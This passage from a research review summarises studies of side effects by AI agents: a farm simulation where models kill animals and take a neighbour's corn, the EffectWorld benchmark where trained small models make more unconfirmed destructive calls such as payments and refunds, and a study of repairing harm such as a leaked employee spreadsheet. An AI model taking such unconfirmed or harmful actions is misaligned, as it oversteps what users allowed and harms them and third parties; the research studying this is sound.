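All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spare farm animals partly because they are worth money. If so, the models are partly protecting the farmer's interests rather than the animals', and an animal that nobody owns gets less protection.

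The models also took corn from a neighbour's field, and mentioning morality did not significantly change how much they took. The simulation stopped the tractor and required a decision whenever an animal was in the way, but it did not require one about the theft, which the researchers think may explain the difference. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of what models do when someone points out a harm and its price, but weaker evidence of whether they would notice a harm by themselves.

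### Tools that declare their effects

Labelling tools by their effects can make harm easier to notice. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office where each tool has a label for one of four effects: calculating something, reading information, making a change that can be corrected later, or making one that can't be undone. Sending an email has the last label, "destructive", because the recipients may already have read it.

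In EffectWorld, an agent fails a task if it changes anything outside the goal, which is close to Klassen and colleagues' broad definition of a side effect. A program can check this because each goal is a set of conditions on a small simulated database. The agent also fails if it makes a destructive call before the user has confirmed it, even if the result is what the user wanted. Confirmation is a practical way to distinguish a payment the user requested from one made in error, which the definition written for insurers did not do. But it protects the user better than it protects other people, since a user can confirm an email that harms its recipient.

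Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive tool calls without confirmation across 498 office tasks, and it changed unrelated items in 10% of the tasks. Training on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% and almost eliminated these violations. On a harder set of office tasks, with unfamiliar requests and irrelevant tools, success rose from 52% to 81%. However, when two contacts had the same first name, the trained model never asked which one the user meant.

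Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the model 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The destructive calls in this shop included paying for an order, cancelling one and requesting a refund.

| Version of the model | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effects shown in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
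| Trained further to prefer correct actions to specific mistakes | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the model more successful but also more likely to spend money without asking. The same happened with three other small models, whose unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. Measuring only the success rate would have missed these increases.

The researchers think this happened because the model had never seen the labels in training, so it learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools, not before destructive actions in general. Showing it the labels reduced unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, and the difference in violations was not statistically significant. The labels clearly help a program detect violations, but the experiment gives much less reason to think they are enough to teach a small model restraint with unfamiliar tools.

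### Repairing harm afterwards

Impact penalties give an agent little reason to repair damage it has already done. If the agent has deleted a file, a stepwise baseline already includes the deletion, and ordinary AUP can even penalise the agent for restoring the file, as it did for mending the vase.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats repair as a separate task, in which the agent starts in a harmful state and must reach a safe one. Among the plans that achieve this, the agent should choose the one with the highest expected value of $R(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions and $R$ is a score for how well it matches people's preferences. The paper assumes that a separate classifier has already labelled each state as harmful or safe, so its method does not define harm itself.

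In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' private information in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the correct channel and tells the people concerned. This restores the permissions, but anyone who read the spreadsheet still knows what was in it. The change in their knowledge is an epistemic side effect that the agent can't reverse.

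Li and colleagues first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their choices. Their answers produced eight criteria for judging a repair, including speed, thoroughness, respect for the user's choices and avoiding new harm. In 1,130 further comparisons, people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, though their priorities varied with the situation. Two people judging the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers interpret this as real disagreement about values, although some of it may reflect careless or uncertain judgement.

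The study tested repairs on 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 either acted directly or generated ten plans and carried out the one that a second model rated highest. Human judges preferred the repairs of the agent whose second model had learned from the 1,130 comparisons. Based on their judgements, this agent would beat the basic agent an estimated 67% of the time, a lead of 120 points on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. With a second model that used only the written criteria, the lead was 75 points, or a 61% chance of winning.

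These ratings compare one repair with another, so they don't measure how often an agent fully undid the damage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible and warn that being able to repair damage could weaken the incentive to prevent it.
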